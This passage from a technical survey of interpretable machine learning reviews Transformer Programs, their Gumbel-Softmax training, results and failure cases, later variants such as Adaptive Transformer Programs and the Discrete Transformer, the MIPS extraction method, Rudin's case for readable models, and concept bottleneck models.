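Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities. Each gate has a set of adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to pick each variable, and each row of the predicate matrix has a set that determines how likely it is to pick each key value. Call all these numbers Φ. They define a probability distribution over complete discrete networks θ, and training minimises the average error of the networks drawn from it:

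loss = E over θ from p(θ | Φ) of [ E over examples (w, y) of [ −log p(y | w; θ) ] ]

Here w is an input, y is the right answer, and E means the average. In practice, the researchers sample one network per training step.

Drawing at random is itself an all-or-nothing step, which would again block the gradient. A standard technique called Gumbel-Softmax, from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), gets around this. It builds on an older trick for drawing one option from a list with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out in two steps. For each option, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u). Then choose the option with the largest log p + g. This picks each option exactly as often as its probability requires. Gumbel-Softmax keeps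 the random g but replaces "choose the largest" with a softmax:

softmax((log p + g) / τ)

The temperature τ determines how sharp the choice is. Suppose a gate picks the token with probability 0.7 and the position with probability 0.3, and the random draws are g = 0.2 for the token and 0.5 for the position. Adding each draw to the natural log of its probability gives −0.16 for the token and −0.70 for the position, so the token gets more weight.

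| Temperature τ | Weight on token | Weight on position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

At a high temperature, the head reads a blend of both variables, and the gradient can show whether more of one or the other would help. At a low temperature, it reads almost entirely one variable. The researchers also apply the softened choice to hard attention during training. They lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, by the same factor at every step, which halves it about every 30 passes. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature too quickly made another system that learns programs perform much worse.

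After training, the researchers replace every distribution with its most likely option and print the network as Python. Each head becomes a function made of "if" statements, with query values that share a key value grouped in the same branch. The printing tool also removes branches that can never run and makes the most common result in each lookup table the default. For one of the bracket tasks below, these steps shortened the program from 9,975 lines to 892.

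### Results on small algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to introduce RASP. Sequences had up to 16 tokens in the two bracket tasks and up to 8 in the others. For each task, the researchers generated 20,000 examples and split them into 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They varied the number of layers, heads and feed-forward blocks, trained each combination from five random starting points, and reported the model that did best on the validation examples.

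In the bracket tasks, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, the network labels each position T if the brackets so far are balanced, P if they could still become balanced, and F if they no longer can. The last column of the table gives results for a version without numerical heads or numerical feed-forward blocks.

| Task | Example | Accuracy (%) | Without numerical parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | abbc → cbba | 99.79 | 99.75 |
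| Histogram (how often each token occurs) | abbc → 1221 | 100 | 83.20 |
| Double-Histogram (how many distinct tokens occur equally often) | abbc → 2112 | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Most-Freq (distinct tokens, most frequent first) | abbc → bac | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Dyck-1 (one type of bracket) |()) → PTPTF | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Dyck-2 (two types of bracket) | ({})(} → PPPTPF | 99.09 | 99.17 |

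Five of the seven programs exceeded 99% accuracy. As expected, accuracy was much lower without the numerical parts on the three tasks that depend mainly on counting. This was not true of the bracket tasks, although the natural way to solve them is to count open brackets.

In Friedman and colleagues' own comparison, standard transformers did better than the programs on most of the algorithmic tasks. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, where the built-in counting may have helped the programs. The abstract's description of the programs as "on par with standard Transformers of comparable size" is therefore generous for the algorithmic tasks. When the researchers doubled both the maximum length and the vocabulary from 8 to 16, both kinds of network got worse, but the programs declined much faster. In the hardest setting, they trailed the standard transformers by more than 50 percentage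 points.

The accuracies in the table are also per token, so a program can score well by getting most of each answer right. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 new Transformer Programs on these seven tasks and two versions of addition, and counted how often the complete answer was right. On six of the seven tasks, the best program got at least 95% of complete answers right. On Most-Freq, the seventh, the best program got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. On addition, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%.

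Even a perfect test score didn't guarantee a correct program. For the histogram task, Lee and colleagues used an automatic solver to search for inputs that would break a program with 100% test accuracy. The solver found that when the input was seven copies of the number 4, the program output six at every position instead of seven.

The code showed that the counting head had correctly produced seven, but the classifier had no label for seven because no training example had needed one. A standard transformer would have had the same gap, but it would have been harder to see from its weights that the counting was right. The researchers added more examples with high counts and retrained the network from five random starting points. All five new models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

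### Results on text

Text has a much larger vocabulary, so one variable per token with a value for every word would be far too wide. For text tasks, Friedman and colleagues described each word by several variables, each with a small number of values. The model learns during training which words share a value. They used only the 10,000 most common words and replaced all others with a marker for unknown words.

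Their main test was named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, organisations, places and other entities in text. They used CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of Reuters news articles with about 14,000 training sentences, and dropped sentences longer than 32 words. The program represented each word with four variables, each with 32 possible values. Precision is the share of the network's marked names that were correct, recall is the share of the true names it found, and F1 combines the two.

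| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The program beat the standard transformer by 5.6 points, almost entirely because it found more of the names. It also beat the baseline that looks at each word in isolation, so it must have used context. But the standard transformer was small, with at most three layers, and was trained on the same sentences as the program, at most about 14,000 of them. Both models started with GloVe, a published set of word vectors, but the standard transformer wasn't a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The result therefore shows only that the restrictions did little harm to performance at this scale.

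In the appendix, the researchers also test four kinds of text classification, on sentences of at most 64 words:

| What the model classifies | Accuracy from word counts only (%) | Standard transformer (%) | Transformer Program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film review, positive or negative | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Sentence, subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
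| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The program scores within a point of the standard transformer on three of the four tasks. But a simple word-count model, which ignores word order, does nearly as well as either on those three, so they hardly test what attention can do. The question-type task does test it, since the program and the standard transformer both beat the word-count model by more than 10 points. On that task, the program scores 3 points below the standard transformer.

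### What the programs look like

The reversal program that Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand has three lines plus a calculation of the sequence length, while the best learned program for the same task has 713 lines, even after shortening. Friedman and colleagues looked most closely at a sorting program of about 300 lines. It came from a network that had two layers with four heads each and was more than 99% accurate.

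The model sorts differently from how a programmer would. At positions 1 and 2, one first-layer head attends to a 1 anywhere in the list, and at positions 3 to 6 it attends to a 4. If the head finds that number, the classifier raises the number's score as the answer for that position. This is a sensible heuristic, since small numbers end up near the front of a sorted list. For example, the list 3, 1, 4, 1 should become 1, 1, 3, 4. The head raises the score of the correct answer at positions 1, 2 and 4, but at position 3 it raises the score of 4 when the answer is 3, and the other heads have to outweigh it.

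A person can understand each of these rules in a few seconds, but the answer depends on a weighted sum of many of them. Nothing in the code shows why that sum should give the right answer, and sometimes it doesn't. Lee and colleagues found that one of their sorting programs, which had scored perfectly on its test sample, turned a list of six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. A conventional sorting algorithm only rearranges numbers, so it could never output a number that wasn't in the list. Lee and colleagues' version of the task allows only 19,530 different lists, yet each of the five networks they trained on ordinary samples got between 4 and 20 of them wrong.

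Friedman and colleagues found that about 80% of the first-layer copying heads across the seven tasks used position as their query or key. Rules of the form "at position 3, look for a 4" have no meaning at positions that training never reached, but the handwritten reversal works at any length its network can represent.

Some learned code is much closer to what a person would write. In the Dyck-2 program, Friedman and colleagues found a circuit that detects brackets closed by the wrong type. A first-layer head copies the previous token to each position. A feed-forward block then reads the current and previous tokens and outputs the code 13 if together they form "(}" or "{)". The number is arbitrary, but the lookup table shows what it means. At nearly every later position, a second-layer head looks for a 13, which gives those positions the information that the string is invalid.

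The programs for text are harder to interpret. To see how the named-entity program tells places from organisations, the researchers listed the variables whose weights differed most between the two labels and worked backwards. One head copies a variable from the previous word, and a particular value of that variable makes "place" more likely. The words with that value include "at" and "In", which makes sense, but also "Saturday" and "match". In the program for question types, "how", "are", "year" and "people" share a value. The reader can look up which words share a value, but often can't say what they have in common.

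Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a program for a complex task is better understood as a collection of separate readable functions than as a single readable algorithm. But they point out that programmers have tools for reading unfamiliar code, and they used an ordinary debugger to step through the sorting program. They found a pair of heads that together pass a token from the early positions to the later ones and another in the opposite direction.

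Tracing one answer can still fall well short of explaining it. Lee and colleagues followed a Most-Freq program of 2,145 lines through the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. One of its heads had correctly counted four 4s. At the second position, the classifier used this count as follows:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
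| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count turns a narrow win for 3 into an easy win for 4. The table shows exactly where the error arises, and such a clean breakdown would be very hard to get from a standard transformer. But it doesn't show why training produced those weights or what they do on other inputs. The researchers write that they did not recover the program's full method for ranking. The program has 96 learned components, many of which feed into one another.

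### Why training misses programs that exist

Friedman and colleagues think the learned programs are clumsy mainly because of optimisation, rather than because the restricted architecture can't express better ones. For many of the tasks, they can write a Transformer Program that would be perfectly accurate, but training fails to find it.

They examined one such failure in detail, using Reverse with 16 tokens and a maximum length of 16. The correct solution is close to the handwritten RASP program. The first head gets the length from the position of the end-of-sequence token, a feed-forward block subtracts the current position, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. The researchers set some parts of the network to this solution before training started and left the rest random. In every case, training also had to find the feed-forward block's internal weights and the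 classifier. Each version had three runs:

| Parts that started out random | Token accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| None of the parts below | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Which variables the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| The first head's matching rule | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Which variables the feed-forward block reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Which variables the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
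| The second head's matching rule | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |

Training easily learned subtraction but was much worse at finding attention settings, even when the rest of the solution was already in place. When training had to choose the second head's variables, accuracy stayed at or below about 20%, although there were only a handful to choose from. One of the three runs with a random rule in the first head reached 99.1%, so the researchers slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the network fails if even a single attention component starts out random. The experiment shows where training gets stuck on this one task, with three runs per version, and training may get stuck elsewhere on other tasks.

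Lee and colleagues found a second problem in the move from soft to discrete choices. Partway through training on addition, when the heads could still read blends of variables, one network got 90.50% of complete answers right. When the researchers converted it into code at that point, the code got only 14.16% right, because the network had come to depend on the blends. Letting the temperature fall for the rest of the run worked better than converting early, but the final score was still only 56.12%.

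Double-Histogram showed the same pattern. With an enlarged training set, five networks that differed only in their random starting points all exceeded 99.89% while their choices were soft, but by the end of training their scores on complete answers were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. Friedman and colleagues reported the best of five runs for each task, so their accuracies show what the method can achieve in a lucky run.

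Adding layers didn't solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand for seven of the nine tasks, and those for the bracket tasks, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, needed six layers. When they then trained six-layer networks, the best result on Dyck-1 was slightly worse than with four layers, and the best on Dyck-2 rose only from 95.75% to 96.50%. Training didn't find a perfect solution to either task, even though six layers were enough for one.

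For Most-Freq, the case for blaming optimisation is weaker. The handwritten solution computes how often each number occurs and where it first appears, then looks up the answer in a single table. The table grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of different values. With N = 8 and V = 6, it has about 260,000 entries. The feed-forward blocks that Friedman and colleagues trained read only two variables at a time, so none of them could hold such a table. The handwritten solution therefore doesn't show that the networks that failed could have represented a correct program. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their solution is the smallest, so a more compact one may exist.

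A richer set of operations would make some programs shorter. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing each query value to match several key values, which would make "attend to every smaller number" a single rule. In preliminary experiments, they found that the networks were about as accurate as before but harder to understand.

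## Later designs that loosen the constraints on learned programs

Two later teams loosened the constraints of Friedman and colleagues' 2023 design. One let attention heads mix matching rules with learned scores. The other replaced categories with ordinary numbers and extracted formulas instead of lookup tables from the trained network.

### Attention that adapts

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) keeps the separate variables of a Transformer Program but changes both kinds of attention head and the training.

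In the 2023 design, two positions either match or they don't. An adaptive head computes two attention patterns, one from a matching rule and one from learned scores that can take any value, as in a standard transformer. A gate g between 0 and 1 mixes them:

A = g × A_rule + (1 − g) × A_score

A small neural network sets g from the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the rule's pattern and a reference pattern. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. A large divergence counts as uncertainty, and the gate should then give more weight to the scores.

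At the start of training, the reference pattern spreads attention evenly over all positions. By the end, about 99.7% of it comes from the position the rule selects. Once the rule's choices are all or nothing, the two patterns nearly match, so the distance is near zero for every input and g is nearly constant. If the published formulas are right, the attention adapts mainly during training and very little in the finished network.

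The counting heads used to add 1 for each matching position. They now add 1 plus an amount that depends on the position. If that amount is 0.1 at the second position and 0.3 at the third, the two b's in "abbc" give 1.1 + 1.3 = 2.4 instead of 2. The network gains information about where the matches were, but a reader can no longer take the result as a count.

The third change concerns how training settles on a choice. Gumbel-Softmax always leaves some weight on the losing options. Lai-Dang and colleagues gradually replace its softmax with sparsemax, which picks the probabilities closest to the scores and can set weak options to exactly zero. In the earlier example of a gate that chooses between the token and the position, softmax at a temperature of 0.5 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. The blend is

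y = (1 − α) × softmax + α × sparsemax

where α rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls.

### Shorter programs, uncertain gains

Lai-Dang and colleagues retrained the 2023 design for comparison. The first row of the table is the letter-and-number pattern task.

| Task | 2023 design (%) | Adaptive (%) | 2023 design (lines) | Adaptive (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern completion | 100 | 100 | 107 | 101 |
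| Reverse | 99.74 | 99.99 | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 99.94 | 99.95 | 199 | 189 |
| Double-Histogram | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945 | 895 |
| Most-Freq | 76.44 | 80.80 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.69 | 99.93 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Dyck-2 | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

Every adaptive program for the harder tasks is shorter, but accuracy changes by more than half a point on only two tasks. The 25-point gain on Double-Histogram depends on an unusually weak baseline. With the original design, Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.40% and Lee and colleagues later reached 98.41%, both higher than the adaptive version's accuracy. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples and Friedman and colleagues on 16,000, which may explain part of the difference.

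The gain on Most-Freq is also in doubt. Lee and colleagues implemented the adaptive changes themselves and trained the modified design from five random starting points. It averaged 64.98% of tokens right, against 81.78% for the unmodified design, and its best run was worse than the unmodified design's worst. This comparison covers only one task and one network size, and their implementation may differ from the original, since the original paper's main text and appendix give opposite definitions of α at the two ends of the temperature range.

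In Lai-Dang and colleagues' ablations on Most-Freq, the new training method alone cut the program from 1,334 lines to 920 but reduced accuracy to 73.61%. The mixed attention alone gave an 896-line program with 77.34% accuracy.

On text, the adaptive programs were again shorter than the 2023 design's and about as accurate. For named-entity recognition, their F1 was 75.1, compared with 75.8 for the 2023 design and 66.6 for a standard transformer. The program that sorts questions into types shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the 2023 design and 83.4% for a standard transformer. But Friedman and colleagues' standard transformer had scored 88.6% on the same question task, so the adaptive programs seem to close the gap with standard transformers partly because they were compared with weaker ones.

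Longer inputs remained difficult. On Reverse, accuracy fell from 99.99% to 83.11% when the maximum length doubled to 16, and to 59.35% when the vocabulary doubled as well. Sorting stayed more accurate, at 87.6% in the hardest setting. Lai-Dang and colleagues report that their programs sorted more accurately than standard transformers at every size and lost less accuracy on Reverse. Friedman and colleagues had found that standard transformers outperformed the 2023 programs on both tasks, so this comparison, too, depends on how well each team trained its standard models.

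### What the line count leaves out

Lai-Dang and colleagues measure readability by the number of lines. They count the branches of each matching rule, the calls that select and combine values, and the operations that produce the final scores. They don't list the gate or the learned attention scores, and neither appears in the example programs they print.

Lai-Dang and colleagues explain that extraction works much as before and that the mixing shows up indirectly, as broader and simpler rules. But if the learned scores still affect attention when the network runs, the printed rules describe only part of what it computes. The 2023 design guaranteed that the code and the network were equivalent, and they don't report a test of whether that still holds.

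Shorter rules aren't necessarily more meaningful, either. In their Double-Histogram example, where the task is to count how many tokens occur equally often, one head's rule shrinks from seven branches to four. Positions 0, 3 and 4 now attend to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 attend to position 6, but it is no clearer than before why position 3 should attend to position 7.

### Formulas instead of tables

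Much of the length of a Transformer Program comes from listing cases one by one. A lookup table may need 64 entries for a function that a person would write as 2a + b. Symbolic regression searches for such a formula by trying combinations of operations until a simple expression fits examples of the function's inputs and outputs. Given that (1, 2) produces 4, (3, 1) produces 7 and (0, 5) produces 5, it could find 2a + b.

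Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used symbolic regression to extract programs from recurrent networks. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state h, at every step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), yₜ = g(hₜ)

The MIPS method looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly on test data, then rewrites its weights in a simpler form without changing what it computes. This can make the extracted code much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the code extracted without the rewriting starts its five variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and mixes them at each step. With the rewriting, the variables hold the last five numbers.

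MIPS next checks whether the hidden states lie on a regular grid and, if they do, replaces them with whole numbers. For instance, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can become 1, 2, 4 and 5. Symbolic regression then finds formulas for f and g. For binary addition, MIPS recovered the method taught in school, including the carried digit.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, 13 of which GPT-4 Turbo couldn't solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had already left out tasks that their recurrent networks failed to learn. MIPS failed when a network stored continuous quantities, as the network for finding the most common number did. MIPS is a post-hoc method, because nothing in the training makes the result readable apart from the search for a small network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues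 (2026) attempt something similar with small transformers.

### A residual stream of single numbers

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) brought formula extraction to transformers by designing an architecture suited to it, the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream at each position is a list of numbers, starting with the input. Each attention head or arithmetic module appends one number and leaves the others unchanged. A variable needs only one dimension and can take fractional values, whereas in a Transformer Program it needs a dimension for every value it can take.

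Each component has learned pointers that determine which numbers it reads. The pointers work like the gates in a Transformer Program, except that Zhang and colleagues train them with Lai-Dang and colleagues' blend of softmax and sparsemax.

Attention only moves information. Each head compares one number at the current position with one number at each earlier position, considers how far apart the positions are, and picks a single position. It then copies a number from there unchanged. The arithmetic happens in small feed-forward modules, which each turn two numbers into one, and in a final weighted sum that gives the answer.

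After training, the researchers use validation data to check whether each head's attention fits one of two descriptions: it always reads from a fixed distance back, or it picks the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For each arithmetic module, they record the inputs and outputs and run PySR on them. PySR is a symbolic regression program that keeps a pool of candidate formulas and repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones. Finally, the researchers work backwards from the answer, dropping terms with very small weights and replacing every intermediate number with its formula until only the inputs remain.

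### From trained parts to a formula

The task parity_last2 shows the whole process. The network reads a string of bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of the last two bits (the current bit a and the previous bit b) is 1.

The trained network has one layer with two heads. Both match the fixed-distance hypothesis with a distance of one, so both copy b, and one of them is redundant. For the arithmetic module, PySR finds

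m = 3.57 × (a − 0.41) × (b − 0.41) − 0.61

and the weighted sum at the end is

output = −0.56m + 0.17a + 0.10b + 0.07b

where the two b terms come from the two heads. There are only four possible inputs:

| a | b | m | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

Substituting the first formula into the second and multiplying out gives 0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab + 0.01. The small discrepancies arise because the printed coefficients have only two decimal places. At full precision, the program's typical error is about one part in a million, and the formula simplifies to

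output = a + b − 2ab

which is a correct formula for parity.

It is less certain that the network computes the answer this way. Zhang and colleagues give ReLU as an example of the function inside the modules, and a small ReLU network can only produce straight-line pieces, so it can't multiply a by b. The module and the formula agree on the four pairs of bits that occur, but they would differ on other numbers. The formula |a − b| would also fit all four cases. Symbolic regression therefore compactly describes what each module outputs on the task, and the pointers show how the modules connect, but the arithmetic inside a module may differ.

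### Results against MIPS

Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from Michaud and colleagues' benchmark. They compared the extracted programs with published results for MIPS, not with standard transformers.

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or difference of the last two numbers; running sum | Solved | Solved |
| Motion of a free body, under gravity or on a spring | Solved | Solved |
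| Maximum or minimum of the last two numbers; whether they are equal | Solved | Solved |
| Absolute value; absolute difference | Solved | Solved |
| Bitwise AND, OR, NOT and XOR | Solved | Solved |
| Parity of the last two bits, of all bits, or of the number of zeros | Solved | Solved |
| Running sum modulo 3; running dot product modulo 2 | Solved | Solved |
| Binary addition | Solved | 99% accuracy |
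| Balanced brackets | Not solved | 98% accuracy |
| Binary division by 3 | Not solved | 67% accuracy |
| Motion in a magnetic field | Not solved | 2% accuracy |
| Five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average | Not applicable | Typical error below 0.01 |

The Discrete Transformer solved 20 of the 24 tasks with whole numbers, and MIPS solved 21. Zhang and colleagues credit MIPS with solving the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, although neither task is in Michaud and colleagues' table. The Discrete Transformer's clearest advance is on the continuous tasks, which MIPS can't handle because it needs whole numbers or bits.

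Some heads matched neither hypothesis. In the network for bitwise AND, one head's attention looked disordered, but neither the later components nor the final sum used its output. Zhang and colleagues found that all such heads on the benchmark were redundant or had negligible effects. This finding is convincing where the extracted program is perfectly accurate, because the program works without those heads.

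The programs can also depend on the training set-up in ways that the simplified formulas don't show. For tasks that need memory, the network receives the ten inputs followed by its own earlier answers. The program for the running sum adds its latest answer to the number nine places back, which is the next input only because every sequence has exactly ten inputs. With twenty inputs, the same code would fetch the wrong number. This method works for a running sum because the latest answer is all the memory the task needs. Division by 3 also needs the current remainder, which doesn't appear among the earlier answers, and this may be why it failed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that carry information along a sequence may need more layers as the sequence grows.

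### Steering training to a different program

Researchers can also change the architecture on purpose and see what training finds instead. To output the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally learns

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is 7 and b is 4, this gives 4 + 3 = 7. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic modules, the network could no longer do this, and its heads instead learned to pick out the larger number and copy it.

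For the spring task, the network usually learns to compute each position of the spring from the two before it and the current input:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

The researchers then hid the last two answers from the network, and it learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

The two rules are equivalent. The first rule gives yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁, and substituting this into the rule for yₜ cancels the yₜ₋₂ terms, which leaves the second rule. With the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, both produce 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0.

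The extracted program shows which rule one network learned, but a network with a different architecture may have learned a different rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scientists could use architectural constraints to look for a law in the form they prefer.

### Testing on problems with known answers

People can easily check an extracted program for parity or a running sum because they already know the right formula. The same knowledge makes the tests easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks such as recognising palindromes, whose rules don't fit PySR's usual operations. Their two hypotheses about attention also reflect what heads typically do on the tasks they kept. When they tried two new tasks, they had to add a hypothesis for looking up a value by its key and bring back soft attention for averaging all the numbers so far. Extraction then worked for both, but the researchers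 knew what to add. On an unfamiliar task, they might see only that a head matches none of their hypotheses.

Training can fail to find even a short, known algorithm. A two-layer Discrete Transformer with two inputs per module failed to learn the parity of the last three bits. Its typical error was 0.47, hardly better than the 0.5 it would get by always answering one half. It succeeded with three inputs per module, but two should be enough, since the first layer could find the parity of two bits and the second layer could combine the result with the third bit. As with the 2023 design, training missed a program that the architecture allows, and the researchers could tell only because they already knew such a program existed.

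For text tasks, nobody has a short correct program to compare the learned one with. The shortest of Lai-Dang and colleagues' text classifiers has 773 lines and labels film reviews with 77.9% accuracy, but neither number measures whether a person can follow how it classifies a review.

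## Networks that reason through named concepts, examples or simple curves

A network can be readable even if it can't be converted into a program. Some networks first describe an image in terms that a person chose, others compare it with pieces of training images, and others replace each weight with a curve that a person can plot. Their designers usually report that these networks lose little or no accuracy. Rudin made the best-known general argument that readability need not reduce accuracy at all.

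### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin's model for predicting re-arrest fits in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

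λ is the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. On a finite dataset, many models are often almost equally accurate although they make different predictions. She calls this collection the Rashomon set and conjectures that, if it is large, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. The conjecture does not provide a way to find that model, and Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally very hard and requires people who know the subject.

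She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these brought significant improvements.

Other comparisons are more mixed, even for structured data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than decision trees and rule lists. In *XNNTab* (2025), the gap between simple and opaque models varied widely across seven datasets. On one, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.701, against 0.716 for XGBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees. On another, the better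 of two simple models reached only 0.448, against 0.638 for XGBoost. The paper also counts its own neural network, which scored 0.634 on the second dataset, as fully interpretable, so the size of the gap depends partly on how broadly researchers define "interpretable".

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) uses learning theory to explain why studies disagree about whether readability lowers accuracy. Requiring a model to be readable limits which models training can produce. Accuracy falls if the requirement excludes all the good ones. But if a good one remains, the limit can improve accuracy by making training less likely to produce a model that fits chance patterns in the data.

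The choice of readable method also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. At predicting numbers, symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each input, did best. Methods that explicitly searched for very small models took much longer to train, which is consistent with Rudin's concession.

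The most accurate systems are often the hardest to read. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 structured datasets and got the best results by combining several kinds. But its main ranking counts how often one method beats another, so a method can rank well above a readable one while being only slightly more accurate. Whether a small difference matters depends on the model's users. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) surveyed 154 people and concluded that they wouldn't use a readable model if it lost too much accuracy.

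Rudin's other claim, that people shouldn't rely on explanations of opaque models, has also been disputed. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that such explanations only approximate what a model does but argue that they can still be useful. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. They also point out that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, and that their colleagues rely on those explanations anyway.

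This is a good reason to show radiologists the highlights. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the network computes, because an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful.

### Predicting concepts before the answer

Concept bottleneck models make a network describe its input before it gives an answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two parts:

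concepts = g(x), answer = f(concepts)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph of a bird. The first part, g, scores each concept on a fixed list, such as "red wing" or "curved beak". The second part, f, predicts the species from these scores alone. The researchers used 112 concepts to distinguish 200 species. They also used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays.

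Because f depends only on the concepts, a person can correct one and see how the answer changes. Suppose the photograph shows a red-winged blackbird, but g misses the red patch. On the bird task, f is a weighted sum. In a simplified version with invented weights, "black body" adds 2 points to the red-winged blackbird's score and "red on wing" adds 3. For Brewer's blackbird, which is black all over, "black body" adds 3 points and "red on wing" subtracts 2.

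| | Black body | Red on wing | Red-winged blackbird | Brewer's blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own concepts | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The person only has to notice the red patch and doesn't need to know the species.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the dataset's own labels. The knee grade runs from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts as a group, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to see a large gain. They call the bird results optimistic, because real people would sometimes misjudge a concept.

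They compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits f to the true concepts, so f never sees g's mistakes. Sequential training first fits g and then fits f to g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once and minimises

(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts)

where λ now sets how much the concepts matter.

| Training | Species wrong (%) | Typical error in knee grade |
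|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 0.441 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 0.418 |
| Independent | 24.0 | 0.435 |

On X-rays, all three versions did at least as well as the standard network. On birds, the joint version came within 2.4 points of the standard network, and the other two were more than 6 points behind. When the true concepts replaced all the predicted ones, independent training gave the best knee grades, because f had learned from true concepts.

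The bottleneck also partly protected against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues trained the networks on images with each species pasted onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%.

A standard network trained on the same birds doesn't seem to represent the concepts as clearly, at least not in a form that a linear classifier can read. When linear classifiers, one for each concept, were fitted to the trained network's internal activity, they got about 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

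### Extra information in the concept scores

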